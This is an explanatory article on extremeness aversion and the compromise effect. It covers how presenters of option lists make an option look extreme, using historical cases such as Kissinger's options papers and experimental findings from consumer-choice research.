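# Making an option look extreme so that people avoid it

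## What it means to make an option look extreme

People tend to like an option less when it lies at the end of the range on offer, a tendency psychologists call extremeness aversion. The person, organisation or AI system that writes the list of options (the presenter) can use this tendency to steer people away from one option (the disfavoured option) and towards another (the favoured option). The presenter can do this without changing either option, by making the disfavoured one look extreme.

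Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, complained about a version of this in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). He wrote that a government department that has to offer the president a choice will typically present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option", so a totally ignorant decision maker could satisfy his departments by picking Option Two of any three.

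One of his aides remembered the same thing. Daalder and Destler (1999), in *The Nixon Administration National Security Council*, published the transcript of a discussion among people who had worked in or around Kissinger's staff. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had handled Soviet affairs, recalled that the staff expected the State Department to send over two extreme options with its own preference in the middle, and so had little faith in most of the policy studies they commissioned. (Both men worked on the White House side of a long feud with the State Department, so some discount is in order.)

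In a popular story that reverses the complaint, Kissinger steers Nixon with the same trick. Philip Odeen, who worked on defence for Kissinger from 1971 to 1973, gave the same gathering a first-hand account that supports part of the story. He said Kissinger always managed to have a range of options backed by different agencies, with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the right and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the left, which made his own answer look moderate. "We were always driving to have a wide range of alternatives," Odeen said, so that Kissinger's would seem reasonable.

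But the outer options in Odeen's story were real positions that agencies supported, unlike a department's straw men. Odeen also didn't claim that Nixon chose any option because of where it stood on the list, and he was badly placed to know. By his own account, he saw the Oval Office during working hours only once, when he went to collect his presidential cufflinks on his last day. Winston Lord, another staff member, said that Kissinger and Nixon consulted alone and ran policy on Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union largely outside the system of options papers. There is decent evidence that Kissinger arranged lists to make himself look moderate, but these witnesses offer none that the arrangement influenced Nixon.

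Landau made a stronger charge in *Kissinger in the White House*, an article for the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. He alleged that Kissinger removed "immediate withdrawal" from the options paper on Vietnam before it reached the National Security Council, which left Kissinger's own plan as the most moderate option. Landau cited no document. Even if he was right, keeping an option off Nixon's list is different from making it look extreme. It would also have put Kissinger's plan at the dovish end of the list, where a dislike of extremes would work against it.

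### The parts of the tactic

The tactic has three parts. A presenter controls the list of options or how people hear them described. This makes one option look extreme, and people avoid it for that reason.

A case must have all of the parts to count. If three builders independently send quotes for a new roof, the most expensive will look extreme and may lose the job because of it, but nobody arranged for it to look that way. Landau's story has a presenter but no extreme-looking option. The last part, that people avoided the option *because* it looked extreme, is the hardest to establish.

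*"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013) recounts the American debate over Afghanistan in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal asked Barack Obama for 40,000 additional troops, and placed the request between an option of 10,000 to 11,000 and an option of 85,000. Obama sent 30,000 and ordered that they begin to withdraw after 18 months. The 85,000 option may have made 40,000 look restrained and so raised the number he approved. He may also have reached 30,000 on the merits, or by reducing whatever number the general asked for. We can't tell without knowing what he would have chosen from a different list. Experimenters can give different lists to different groups of people, as they have done with cameras, so the serious evidence on this subject comes from experiments rather than memoirs.

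The people choosing can also recognize the tactic. Earlier in 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had given Obama's senior advisers a set of options with his recommendation in the middle. "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was," the journalist Bob Woodward wrote. But recognizing the tactic does not solve the problem. A former White House official told the journalist Rosa Brooks that when commanders expect the president to halve every number, those who need 50,000 troops ask for 100,000. The middle option is then no longer the one the presenter wants, and a chooser who splits the difference does not know what the presenter needs.

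A wide range of options is not suspicious in itself. Morton Halperin designed Kissinger's options system to give the president a real choice, according to The New York Review of Books, which also observed that the man who frames the questions often determines the answers. Michael Guhin, a junior member of the staff, remembered a 137-page paper on chemical and biological weapons with seven issues to decide and more options under each than he could recall, and he thought this part of the process worked. A presenter is using the tactic when he includes an option only to change how the others look, rather than because he thinks someone might sensibly choose it.

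### Three methods and a library

To tell the methods apart, suppose a town has to set its library's yearly budget. It can spend $2.0 million and keep the present opening hours, or spend $2.4 million and add Sundays. The town treasurer wants the smaller budget and also writes the leaflet that goes to every resident.

She can change the other options. Suppose she adds a budget of $1.6 million, which would close the library two days a week. She does not want it and expects few people to vote for it, but it makes $2.4 million the highest of three proposals instead of one of two, and puts $2.0 million in the middle. If the head librarian were writing the leaflet, she would add a budget of $2.8 million instead, so that $2.4 million was in the middle and $2.0 million looked stingy. The Sunday opening and its price are the same in both leaflets.

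She can leave the list unchanged and attach an extremity label, a word such as "radical" or "extremist", to the option or to the people who back it. The leaflet now refers to "the radical budget", or mentions that library extremists back it. A resident learns nothing about hours or costs from this.

The treasurer can also attack an exaggerated version of the option. At the public meeting, she argues that the town cannot keep its library open day and night, which nobody has proposed. Residents may rightly agree with her and go home believing that they have rejected the $2.4 million budget. Logic textbooks call this a straw man. Kissinger used the phrase more loosely, for absurd alternatives listed beside the real ones rather than in place of them.

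In practice, presenters combine these methods. *The Irony of Vietnam*, a book by Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts quoted in The National Interest, describes policy papers that offered "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war" around a middle course. This is Gelb and Betts's summary, and the officials may have used politer words. But if a paper did describe withdrawal as humiliating defeat, it put an unwanted option at the end of the range, gave it a damning name and presented the worst version of it as the only version.

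### What the rest of the list should not change

In the study of choice, the choice set is all the options before the chooser. Adding a $1.6 million budget in the library example changes the choice set. The frame is the wording, order and comparisons the presenter uses to describe the options, so calling a budget radical changes the frame.

The standard economic account of rational choice assumes that a person's preference between two options does not depend on what else is on the list. A resident who prefers $2.4 million to $2.0 million when they are the only proposals should still prefer it when $1.6 million is added. She may switch to $1.6 million if she likes it better than both, but its presence should not make her switch from $2.4 million to $2.0 million. Formally, if someone chooses *x* from a set *S*, and *T* is a subset of *S* that contains *x*, then she also chooses *x* from *T*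 (leaving aside ties). A resident who chooses $2.0 million from the list of three and $2.4 million from the list of two breaks this rule.

Counting votes across a whole town can test this assumption. Suppose 100 residents split evenly between two budgets, and then a third is added. If everyone's preferences stay the same, the third budget can take votes from the original two, but neither of those can gain any. Now suppose the count is 10 votes for $1.6 million, 55 for $2.0 million and 35 for $2.4 million. The middle budget has gained five votes, which could not happen if preferences were fixed.

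Researchers often use a less demanding measure called the relative share, which is the fraction of people choosing either of two given options who chose the first. Here the relative share of the $2.0 million budget against the $2.4 million one has risen from 50% to 61% (55 out of 90). This measure needs more careful interpretation, because a new option can take more people from one of the older options than from the other without anyone changing their mind about those two. In the library case, however, the people who switch to $1.6 million should mostly be those who prefer to spend less and would otherwise have chosen $2.0 million, so their leaving should lower its relative share. Since the share rose instead, the list itself is the likely cause.

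The assumption only makes sense if the extra option gives people no new information. A resident who sees a $1.6 million budget on an official leaflet might infer that the town is short of money, which would be a good reason to turn against Sunday opening. But the treasurer included the option for effect, so it was not evidence about the town's finances.

### Neighbouring tactics

Several other ways of influencing a choice look similar, and the evidence for one of them is not evidence for another.

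Gain-loss framing describes the same outcome by what people gain or by what they lose. The treasurer might say that a budget keeps four of the town's five reading rooms open, or that it closes one. People can react differently to the two descriptions, but neither makes the budget look more extreme than the alternatives.

The attraction effect also involves adding an option, so people confuse it with the treasurer's first method. The added option is a decoy, a clearly inferior version of the favoured one, such as another $2.0 million budget with shorter hours. The decoy makes the original $2.0 million budget look like a good deal, but it does not stretch the range, so $2.4 million is no more extreme than before.

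Lying is the easiest tactic to distinguish from making an option look extreme. If the treasurer writes that Sunday opening would double everyone's property tax, and it would not, she has made a statement that residents can show is false. She can add a third budget without writing anything false. Calling an option "radical" is harder to judge as true or false, because the word has no agreed threshold. Describing an exaggerated version of the option comes closest to lying, and becomes a lie if the treasurer says that her opponents proposed it.

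### Three meanings of "extreme"

Much of the tactic's force comes from the fact that "extreme" has three meanings. An extreme option can be one at the end of a particular list, one that few people support, or one that is far from what is right, such as one that is much too expensive or much too cruel.

An option's place in a list, its popularity and its value are separate matters. The $2.4 million budget is at the top of the treasurer's list, but a poll might still find that most of the town wants it. Whether Sunday opening is worth $400,000 a year depends on how many people would come and what else the money could buy, not on the leaflet's layout. A budget in the middle of the list could have wide support and still be a waste of money.

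Odeen's recollections include a case that fits only the first meaning. After the 1972 election, he said, the White House cleaned out the arms control agency, and its new leaders put it to the right of the Joint Chiefs. This left Kissinger's staff, which had been the sensible middle, on the left and "often exposed". Odeen describes a shift in the agency's position but no change in what the staff recommended.

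Someone choosing between options has a strong reason to avoid those that are far from right, and a weaker reason to be wary of those that hardly anyone supports, since other people may know something she does not. An option's place at the end of a list gives her a reason to avoid it only if she can trust whoever drew up the list to have centred it somewhere sensible. The presenter changes the option's position on the list, which is the easiest thing to change, and leaves her to infer that the option is unpopular or far from right.

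Placing an option between two extremes also makes it look more reasonable. In Vietnam, according to The National Interest, the middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, between total withdrawal and dramatic escalation, and each time officials framed it as the only reasonable choice. Each increase may well have been moderate compared with the alternatives, but over the years the increases added up to an enormous commitment of lives and money.

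## How adding options turns one of them into an extreme

The standard account of how the other options in a list change people's choices is Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992). The paper tests extremeness aversion on ordinary consumer products.

They ran 22 experiments on this and a related idea, with 100 to 220 people in each. The participants were students at three universities on the American West Coast, about two-thirds in business and the rest in psychology, who filled in a questionnaire in class. Many of the choices came with colour pictures and descriptions from a real retail catalogue. In several studies, the students knew that some of them, drawn at random, would receive what they had picked.

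One group chose from a short list and another from a longer one. Nobody chose from both, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. This design can show a shift in choices between the groups, but not that any particular person changed their mind.

### Three cameras

In one experiment with Minolta cameras, 106 people chose between a basic model at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99, and split evenly. Another 115 people chose from the same two cameras plus a top model at $469.99. In this group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

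The share of the $239.99 model relative to the $169.99 model rose from 50% to 72% (57 out of 79). This is the compromise effect, in which an option gains share relative to a rival when an added option puts it in the middle. The basic model's share of all choices fell by 28 percentage points, although its price, features and description did not change.

The new camera took only 21% of the choices, so it can't account for all of that loss. The middle camera's own share rose by seven points, which couldn't happen if preferences were fixed, but a rise that small could easily be chance in groups of this size. The change in relative share (22 points, with a standard error of about 7) is much too large to be chance, so the case against fixed preferences depends on that change.

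### The betweenness inequality

The meaning of a change in relative share depends on which options the new option's buyers would otherwise have chosen. The people who bought the $469.99 camera presumably cared about features and were willing to pay that much. Without it, most of them would have bought the $239.99 camera rather than the $169.99 one, so adding it should have taken more buyers from the middle camera than from the cheapest.

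Simonson and Tversky turned this intuition into a test, the betweenness inequality. Call the cheapest camera *x*, the middle one *y* and the dearest *z*. Write P(*y*; *x*) for the fraction who choose *y* when only *x* and *y* are on offer, and P(*y*; *x* | *z*) for the relative share of *y* against *x* when *z* is on the list too. If *y* lies between *x* and *z* on every attribute, then

P(*y*; *x*) ≥ P(*y*; *x* | *z*) and P(*y*; *z*) ≥ P(*y*; *z* | *x*).

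In words, adding an option at one end of the range should never improve the middle option's standing against the other end.

A little algebra shows what the inequality assumes. Let *s* be the share of people who choose *z* from the full list, and let *q* be the fraction of those people who like *y* better than *x*. If preferences are fixed, then taking *z* away sends its buyers to whichever of the other two they prefer, and

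P(*y*; *x*) = (1 − *s*) × P(*y*; *x* | *z*) + *s* × *q*.

The inequality holds whenever *q* is at least as large as P(*y*; *x* | *z*). This condition, which is hard to dispute, means that buyers of the top camera prefer the middle camera to the basic one at least as often as everyone else does.

With the camera figures, the equation becomes 0.50 = 0.79 × 0.72 + 0.21 × *q*, so *q* is about −0.33, which is impossible for a fraction of people. The middle camera took 50% of the choices in the original pair. It should have taken 57% even if every buyer of the top camera had ranked the basic model above the middle one, which would be unusual, and 72% or more if their tastes were ordinary.

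The effect appeared again when both groups had the same information about the market. Simonson and Tversky showed everyone five cameras, including these three, before asking one group to choose from two and the other from three. They did this to test whether the $469.99 camera had changed people's choices by giving them information. People who thought $239.99 was a lot to pay might have learned that Minolta sells cameras at twice the price, and chosen differently even though their preferences were fixed.

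### An option nobody could have

In the camera experiment, the new option changed how people saw the other two and also took customers from them. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), the first test of the compromise effect, separated these two effects in an earlier experiment with calculator batteries.

The batteries that lasted longer were more likely to corrode. Of 126 students who chose between a 12-hour battery with a 2% chance of corrosion and a 14-hour battery with a 4% chance, 43% took the 14-hour one. Another group of 119 also saw a 16-hour battery with a 6% chance, marked as unavailable, and 60% of them took the 14-hour battery. A third group of 124 instead saw an unavailable 10-hour battery that never corroded, and only 34% took the 14-hour one.

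All three groups could choose from exactly the same two batteries. In the equation above *s* is zero, so the relative share should not have moved at all. The 17-point rise from 43% to 60% is well beyond chance. The nine-point fall from 43% to 34% is less secure. (The 1992 article reports a larger effect of 26 points, but this compares the two lists of three with each other, 60% against 34%, rather than with the pair alone.)

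This result is useful to a presenter because an option that people can't choose won't take votes from the one the presenter favours. The library treasurer from the earlier example could mention a $1.6 million budget that the council has already ruled out. It would take no votes from her favoured $2.0 million, and $2.4 million would still be the biggest number in the leaflet.

A range can also be shifted instead of stretched. Simonson took five calculators, each with more functions than the last and a higher chance of a defect, and offered each group three neighbouring ones. The 16-function calculator was the middle option in one list and had the fewest functions in another. Both lists included a 24-function model. Among people who chose one of these two, 51% picked the 16-function calculator when it was the middle option and 37% when it had the fewest functions.

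The experiment covered five kinds of product and 372 marketing students. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was not, though one mouthwash gained only two points. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 11 cases, but one of those nine met only a lenient standard.

### Low quality puts people off more than high price

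In the cases so far, people avoided both ends of the range similarly, but they often avoid one end more than the other. Simonson and Tversky offered four groups of 51 to 58 students different selections from three cassette players. The percentages choosing each player were as follows.

| Cassette player | Cheapest and middle | Middle and dearest | Cheapest and dearest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
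| Emerson, $39.99 | 45 | – | 51 | 9 |
| Mid-line Sony, $64.99 | 55 | 40 | – | 48 |
| Top Sony, $149.99 | – | 60 | 49 | 43 |

The Emerson competed well with either Sony alone, and 51% of people chose it over the more expensive one. When both Sonys were on the list, only 9% chose the Emerson, while nearly five times as many chose the more expensive Sony.

Being the most expensive option reduced a player's share much less than being the worst. Adding the Emerson to the two Sonys made the mid-line Sony a compromise, but its share relative to the top Sony rose only from 40% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups this small can miss a moderate effect, so being the most expensive may still reduce a player's share.

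This is one-sided extremeness aversion, which Simonson and Tversky call polarization. People avoid the extreme on one attribute (here low quality) but not on the other (high price). They found it with several other products, including binoculars. When people chose between a pair with 7× magnification at $20 and a 17× pair at $44, 45% chose the 7× pair. Other groups could also choose a 12× pair, priced at $28, $32 or $36. Among people in those groups who chose either the 7× or the 17× pair, the share choosing the 7× pair fell to 26%, 24% and 7% respectively. These groups had only about 40 people each, but the share fell in all three.

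Simonson and Tversky weren't sure why the ends differ. They guessed that people buy things for their quality and see price only as the means, so the lowest quality on a list bothers them more than the highest price. Choices between gambles gave this some support, because people cared most about the chance of winning and avoided the lowest chance more than the smallest prize. The type of product doesn't determine whether the pattern is one-sided, since a different selection of Minolta cameras, starting with a compact at $84.99, also produced the one-sided pattern.

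The library treasurer wants people to avoid the more expensive budget, so she has to make a high price look extreme, which had the weaker effect in these experiments. The head librarian has an easier job, because adding a $2.8 million budget makes the $2.0 million budget the low-quality extreme. But taxpayers may not think about a library the way students think about a cassette player, and people who will never visit the library may care only about its price.

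### A toy calculation

Simonson and Tversky explained all of this by assuming that when people compare options, a disadvantage weighs more than an advantage of the same size. Psychologists had already found that people mind a loss from their current situation more than they enjoy an equal gain. Simonson and Tversky's new idea was that people also treat an option's disadvantage relative to another option as a kind of loss.

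We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how this produces a compromise effect. The cheap option scores (0, 2) for quality and cheapness, the middle one (1, 1) and the expensive one (2, 0). We compare each option with every other option, add up its advantages and subtract twice its disadvantages.

If only the cheap and middle options are on offer, the cheap one is better by 1 on price and worse by 1 on quality, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. The middle one is better by 1 on quality and worse by 1 on price, so it also scores −1, and the two tie. The middle and expensive options, when offered alone, tie at −1 for the same reason. The cheap and expensive options differ by 2 on each attribute, so they tie at 2 − 4 = −2.

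With all three on the list, each option adds up its scores from two comparisons:

| Option | Against its first rival | Against its second rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (0, 2) | −1 (middle) | −2 (dear) | −3 |
| Middle (1, 1) | −1 (cheap) | −1 (dear) | −2 |
| Dear (2, 0) | −2 (cheap) | −1 (middle) | −3 |

The middle option now wins, although it tied with each of the others when only those two were offered. Its disadvantages relative to either end option are small. Each end option is also compared with the opposite end, against which it has a large advantage and a large disadvantage, and people give the disadvantage more weight.

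The choice to count disadvantages 2 times as much as advantages is arbitrary. If they count λ times as much, the middle option scores 2(1 − λ) and each end scores 3(1 − λ). The middle option scores higher for any λ above 1, and the effect disappears when λ is 1 because all three options score zero.

The effect becomes one-sided if disadvantages in quality count double and disadvantages in price count once. The totals for the cheap, middle and expensive options are then −3, −1 and 0. Adding the expensive option widens the middle one's lead over the cheap one from 1 to 2, but adding the cheap option leaves the gap between the middle and expensive ones at 1. Choices among the cassette players roughly fit this pattern, with a big penalty for the Emerson and little or none for the top Sony.

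The toy model leaves out a lot. It gives scores rather than market shares, and it doesn't account for someone who simply loves good cameras. Simonson and Tversky developed a fuller model based on the same kind of pairwise comparison in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993). Some rival explanations don't give disadvantages extra weight.

### Which side to add to

A presenter can make the disfavoured option an endpoint by adding an option beyond the favoured one. The treasurer favours $2.0 million, so she added $1.6 million. If she had added $2.8 million because it sounds outrageous, the budget she dislikes would have been in the middle, which might well have helped it.

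A new option that is too close to the favoured one will take its supporters. For this reason, Simonson placed the added option some distance away in his tests with televisions and apartments. A treasurer who added a budget of $1.95 million might split the thrifty vote and let Sunday opening win.

The favoured option also has to be a reasonable deal, because a longer list gives people more to compare it with. Simonson and Tversky asked students to choose between petrol with octane ratings of 87, 90 and 93, after telling them that a higher rating improves the performance of most cars. The 87 cost $1.01 a gallon and the 93 cost $1.21. When the 90 cost $1.08, it did better on the list of three than in pairs, and its relative share against the 87 rose from 61% to 70%. When it cost $1.14, its relative share against the 87 *fell*, from 42% to 32%. It was in the middle both times, and six cents made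 the difference. (Only some of these comparisons were statistically significant one by one, but a similar test with computers moved the same way.)

A presenter can also create an endpoint by taking an option away. In *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*, Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008) asked 152 Duke University students to order meals on an imaginary road trip. About a week later, the students bought a real McDonald's lunch from one of the same menus. When the menu had soft drinks of 12, 16, 21 and 32 ounces, 26% of those who bought a drink at the real lunch took 21 ounces or more. When the 12-ounce drink was missing, 16 ounces became the smallest size and 39% took 21 ounces or more. A person who wants 12 ounces should settle for 16, so removing the 12-ounce drink should not have moved anyone up to 21. The share rose by about the same amount in the imaginary orders.

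Adding a 44-ounce drink as the largest size had almost no effect at the real lunch, where 61% bought the 16-ounce drink with or without it. Sharpe and colleagues concluded from their three studies together that adding a larger size also pushes people towards bigger drinks, but among these students only removing the smallest size made much difference.

Adding an option to make another look extreme should work best on people who have not made up their minds. Simonson and Tversky expected the other options to matter little to someone who buys the same brand every time, and more to someone unsure what the options are worth. A resident who has campaigned for Sunday opening for ten years will not abandon it because a leaflet adds a third number.

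### How a decoy differs

The decoy in the attraction effect is also placed on the favoured option's side, but it has no advantage over that option. An example is a second $2.0 million budget that buys shorter hours and saves nothing. A $1.6 million budget also buys fewer hours, but it saves money.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered the effect with 153 business students and six kinds of choice, including cars, beers and restaurants. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. It is called an "asymmetrically dominated" alternative because it is clearly worse than the first beer, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

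Across the six kinds of choice, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help by about nine points on average. In one comparison, a car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. These gains violate regularity, a condition in most theories of choice that says adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one. When the added option is a new extreme, it may take enough choices from the middle option to hide such a gain, but a decoy takes so few that the gain is easy to see.

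A decoy with a rating of 40 stretches the range of quality slightly, so it looks like a new extreme. Huber and colleagues also tested decoys that stretched the range further, such as a $1.80 beer with a rating of 30. Both kinds of decoy raised the favoured option's share by about 13 points. If stretching the range were the cause, the more extreme decoys should have raised the share more.

Simonson and Tversky explained decoys by a principle they called tradeoff contrast, which is separate from extremeness aversion. People judge whether extra quality is worth its price partly by comparing it with the other bargains on offer, so a terrible bargain makes a fair one look good. The toy calculation can also produce this effect. The options (1, 1) and (2, 0) tie at −1. Adding a decoy at (0, 1), which is worse than the first option on one attribute and equal on the other, raises the first option's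 score to 0 and leaves the second at −1, while the decoy scores −5.

Real lists often combine the two. In another of the 1992 experiments, people chose between a small Emerson microwave oven and a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off. Adding a still larger Panasonic at only 10% off raised the first Panasonic's share from 43% to 60%. The experiment doesn't show whether the share rose because the new oven was a poor deal or because it was the biggest and most expensive of the three.

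At the end of their article, Simonson and Tversky describe a bread-baking machine that the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold for $275. The company then added a larger one for $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the old one almost doubled. There was no comparison group of shops without the $429 machine, so something else may have raised sales. As far as Simonson and Tversky knew, the company had not planned this effect, so it wouldn't count as an example of the tactic even if the new machine caused the increase.

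Decoys may also need attributes to be presented as numbers to work. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, pointed out that shoppers rarely see every attribute this way. Someone buying a television looks at the picture on the screen rather than comparing quality ratings of 7.3 and 8.8. The researchers knew of only five studies that had found the effect with choices that were not highly stylised. In their own experiments, it usually did not appear when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph.

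There are exceptions. When Simonson and Tversky let students handle samples of paper towels and facial tissues, 28% chose the good tissues when they were the only tissues offered, and 42% did when poor tissues were also offered. A more recent paper on decoys in games, *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games*, also cites evidence of the effect in real shops and online purchases. But a treasurer's leaflet is much closer to the stylised cases, since it presents a library as a price and a number of opening hours.

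The treasurer would also find a decoy harder to defend. If a resident asks why the leaflet includes a $2.0 million budget with shorter hours, she has no good answer, because nobody could sensibly prefer it to the other $2.0 million budget. But a $1.6 million budget might be some residents' first choice, so she can say she included it for them, and it would be hard to prove that she didn't.

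## Why people avoid extremes, and how reliably they do

Adding a $1.6 million budget to the library leaflet could help the treasurer for several reasons, and it matters to her which one is right. If residents take the list as evidence of what a library ought to cost, the effect should disappear once they learn that she added the cheapest budget only to influence their choice. If they pick the middle option out of habit, knowing this may make little difference. Psychologists and economists have offered at least five explanations. More than one may be true, and each fits some of the results poorly.

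### Disadvantages that weigh more than advantages

Simonson and Tversky's own explanation, which the toy calculation illustrated, is that a disadvantage weighs more than an advantage of the same size.

The main evidence for the loss-aversion explanation is a difference between price and quality. Other psychologists had argued that loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, is weak or absent when the loss is money spent on a purchase. If so, low quality should hurt an option more than a high price does. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, pooled 83 comparisons from 13 studies and found this pattern: adding a high-quality option took more buyers from the opposite end of the list than adding a low-quality one did. Without the independent evidence about prices, the explanation could fit any pattern, because the toy calculation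 can predict that people avoid either end, or both, depending on the weights chosen.

Adding up an option's merits can't by itself produce a compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves this for a model in which people rank the options on each attribute and combine the ranks. Of three options, the cheapest ranks first on price and third on quality, the most expensive ranks third on price and first on quality, and the middle one ranks second on both, so each option's ranks add up to 4. If one attribute counts for more, the option that ranks first on it moves ahead, so the middle option never beats both of the others.

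The same kind of model does produce the attraction effect. If one option is cheaper and the other has better quality, each ranks first on one attribute and second on the other, so both have a total of 3. A decoy with the worst quality and a price between the two pushes the expensive option from second to third on price and leaves the cheap option's ranks unchanged. The cheap option then wins because its total is lower, at 3 against 4. People could fall for decoys just by adding up ranks, but to favour the middle option they must do something else, such as giving extra weight to big disadvantages.

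The explanation only applies where people trade one thing off against another. Yet an experiment described below found that people also avoid the end of a range when they guess the score of a basketball game. Guessing involves no such trade-off, since a high guess is just further from the other guesses.

### A middle choice is easier to defend

Simonson proposed in 1989 that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. They may need to justify the choice to a boss or a spouse, or only to themselves.

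A decoy gives people a very good reason to choose the favoured option, which is indisputably better than the decoy whatever the boss's tastes. The reason for choosing a middle option is weaker. Such an option offers some of both attributes, and if the boss's tastes are unknown, it limits how wrong the choice can be. But Simonson also noted that a middle option might be harder to defend because it isn't the best at anything.

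He compared people who expected to justify their choices to others with people who did not. Both the attraction effect and the compromise effect tended to be stronger among those who expected to justify themselves, although the argument for expecting this was less clear for the compromise effect. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites later research consistent with this, which found a stronger compromise effect when people chose for someone else than for themselves.

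Evidence from other species makes it hard to explain the attraction effect by justification alone. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, list studies that found it in hummingbirds, honeybees, frogs and even slime moulds, none of which have to justify their choices to others. These studies used decoys, so they don't count against justification as a reason for choosing the middle. But people also favour the middle in questionnaires when nobody will ask them to explain their answers, which is hard to square with that reason. Simonson can reply that they are justifying the choice to themselves, but then it is hard to think of a choice that would prove him wrong.

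If he is right, the treasurer should prefer a show of hands to a secret ballot. Choosing the middle can be sensible for someone who will have to answer for the decision. It may be less good for the people she is deciding for, who would get the option easiest to defend rather than the one that suits them best.

### What people learn from a list

Suppose someone moves to a cold country and has to buy her first winter coat. She doesn't know how thick it should be, but she knows she feels the cold about as much as other people do. If the shop sells three thicknesses, the middle one is a good guess, because the shop presumably stocks coats that suit its customers. If it also sold a much thicker coat, she would be right to buy a thicker one than before.

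The economists Birger Wernerfelt (1995) and Emir Kamenica (2008) developed this information account, in which people use the range of options to work out what would suit them. On this account, avoiding extremes is reasonable if whoever set the range did so to suit the people choosing from it.

One piece of evidence for this explanation is that people who know a product well show a weaker compromise effect, according to research that Lang (2026) reviews in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*. An experienced skier, for example, doesn't need a shop's help to choose a coat. But most of the other explanations also predict this weaker effect, because people who know what they want rely less on any rule for choosing.

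The evidence against the information account comes from experiments in which people could learn little or nothing from the list of options. In their camera experiment, Simonson and Tversky showed everyone the same five models beforehand and still found a compromise effect. If the information account were right, the people who then chose from two cameras should have used what they knew about the whole market, just as the people who chose from three did. They could still have wondered why the experimenters had picked those particular cameras, but that is a much weaker clue. In the microwave oven experiment, participants also studied five ovens beforehand, and adding the poorly discounted one still increased the share of people who chose the next cheaper oven.

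Simonson and Tversky's experiment with gifts supports a similar point about comparisons in general. Students chose between combinations of cash and coupons for books or CDs, knowing that one student would receive their chosen gift. In the early choices, an extra coupon cost one group $5 in cash and the other group $15. Both groups then chose between gifts where an extra coupon cost $10. Of the students who had seen the $5 price, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 price. A similar shift with computers could be sensible, as Simonson and Tversky granted, because buyers can learn from earlier prices what memory normally costs. That reason doesn't apply to the gifts, because students already know what $10 is worth to them.

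So the treasurer can't assume that only residents who trust her will be misled. Some might know that nobody wants the $1.6 million budget and still find $2.4 million a bit much.

### Habit

People may choose the middle out of habit. Itamar Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood argued this in a 2017 article, which UCLA Anderson Review summarises in *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground*.

Some of the evidence compares people of different ages. Aimee Drolet and Reid Hastie asked nearly 200 people between 18 and 90 to choose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars from lists of three options. Young adults chose the middle option 41% of the time and older people nearly 61%. Random picking would give 33%. In a video game with four such choices, children aged seven to eight chose the middle option about twice on average, and children a year older chose it 2.5 times. Random picking would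 give 1.3. An earlier study of twins suggested that people may partly inherit the tendency to choose the middle option.

These figures show how often people chose the middle option, but not whether they chose it because it was in the middle. Everyone in Drolet and Hastie's study apparently saw three options, so the older people may simply have liked mid-priced seats. To rule that out, the researchers would have to offer the same seat as the cheapest or most expensive option in another list.

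If people chose the middle option out of habit, they should also choose it quickly and easily. But in Simonson's 1989 experiments, people who picked a compromise had made more elaborate and difficult decisions. Research that Rosendo-Rios and Shukla cite found a stronger compromise effect when people had plenty of time. And habit alone can't explain why students avoided the cheapest cassette player so much more than the most expensive one.

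Even so, a rule like "take the middle one" would serve people well if most lists had a sensible middle option. Simonson, Sela and Sood think people can overcome the habit, partly because they may not know they have it and would see it as a weakness if they did. An opponent of the treasurer might weaken the habit by asking residents whether they always order the medium size.

### Balance within an option

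Chernev (2004) argued in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* that an option can look moderate because its own ratings match, as well as because it falls between the other options. For example, three phones at the same price might each have two ratings out of 100: 60 and 60 for the first, 70 and 50 for the second, and 80 and 40 for the third. The second phone is in the middle, but many people will see the first as the compromise.

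Chernev tested this on 360 students with cordless phones, wine and sunscreen. When no option was balanced, meaning equally rated on its attributes, students chose the middle one 44.4% of the time. When an option at the end was balanced, the middle option's share was 21.1%, and the balanced one took between 57% and 60%. Adding a balanced option at the end of a list of two lowered its neighbour's relative share from 64% to 52%. This is the opposite of the compromise effect, and the explanation based on disadvantages doesn't account for it, because the neighbour still had only small disadvantages against either end.

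The idea that people choose what they can justify fits the results better. Chernev asked some of the students which option was easiest to justify. In lists without a balanced option, 57.0% named the middle one, but only 23.7% did when a balanced option was at the end. People may, however, call an option easy to justify because they have already chosen it. In a second experiment, one participant's reason was "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong".

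The same experiment linked choosing the balanced option to a dislike of extremes. Depending on the list, between 65% and 78% of students predicted that a person who disliked risky or extreme decisions would choose the balanced option, compared with between 9% and 33% for a person who liked such decisions.

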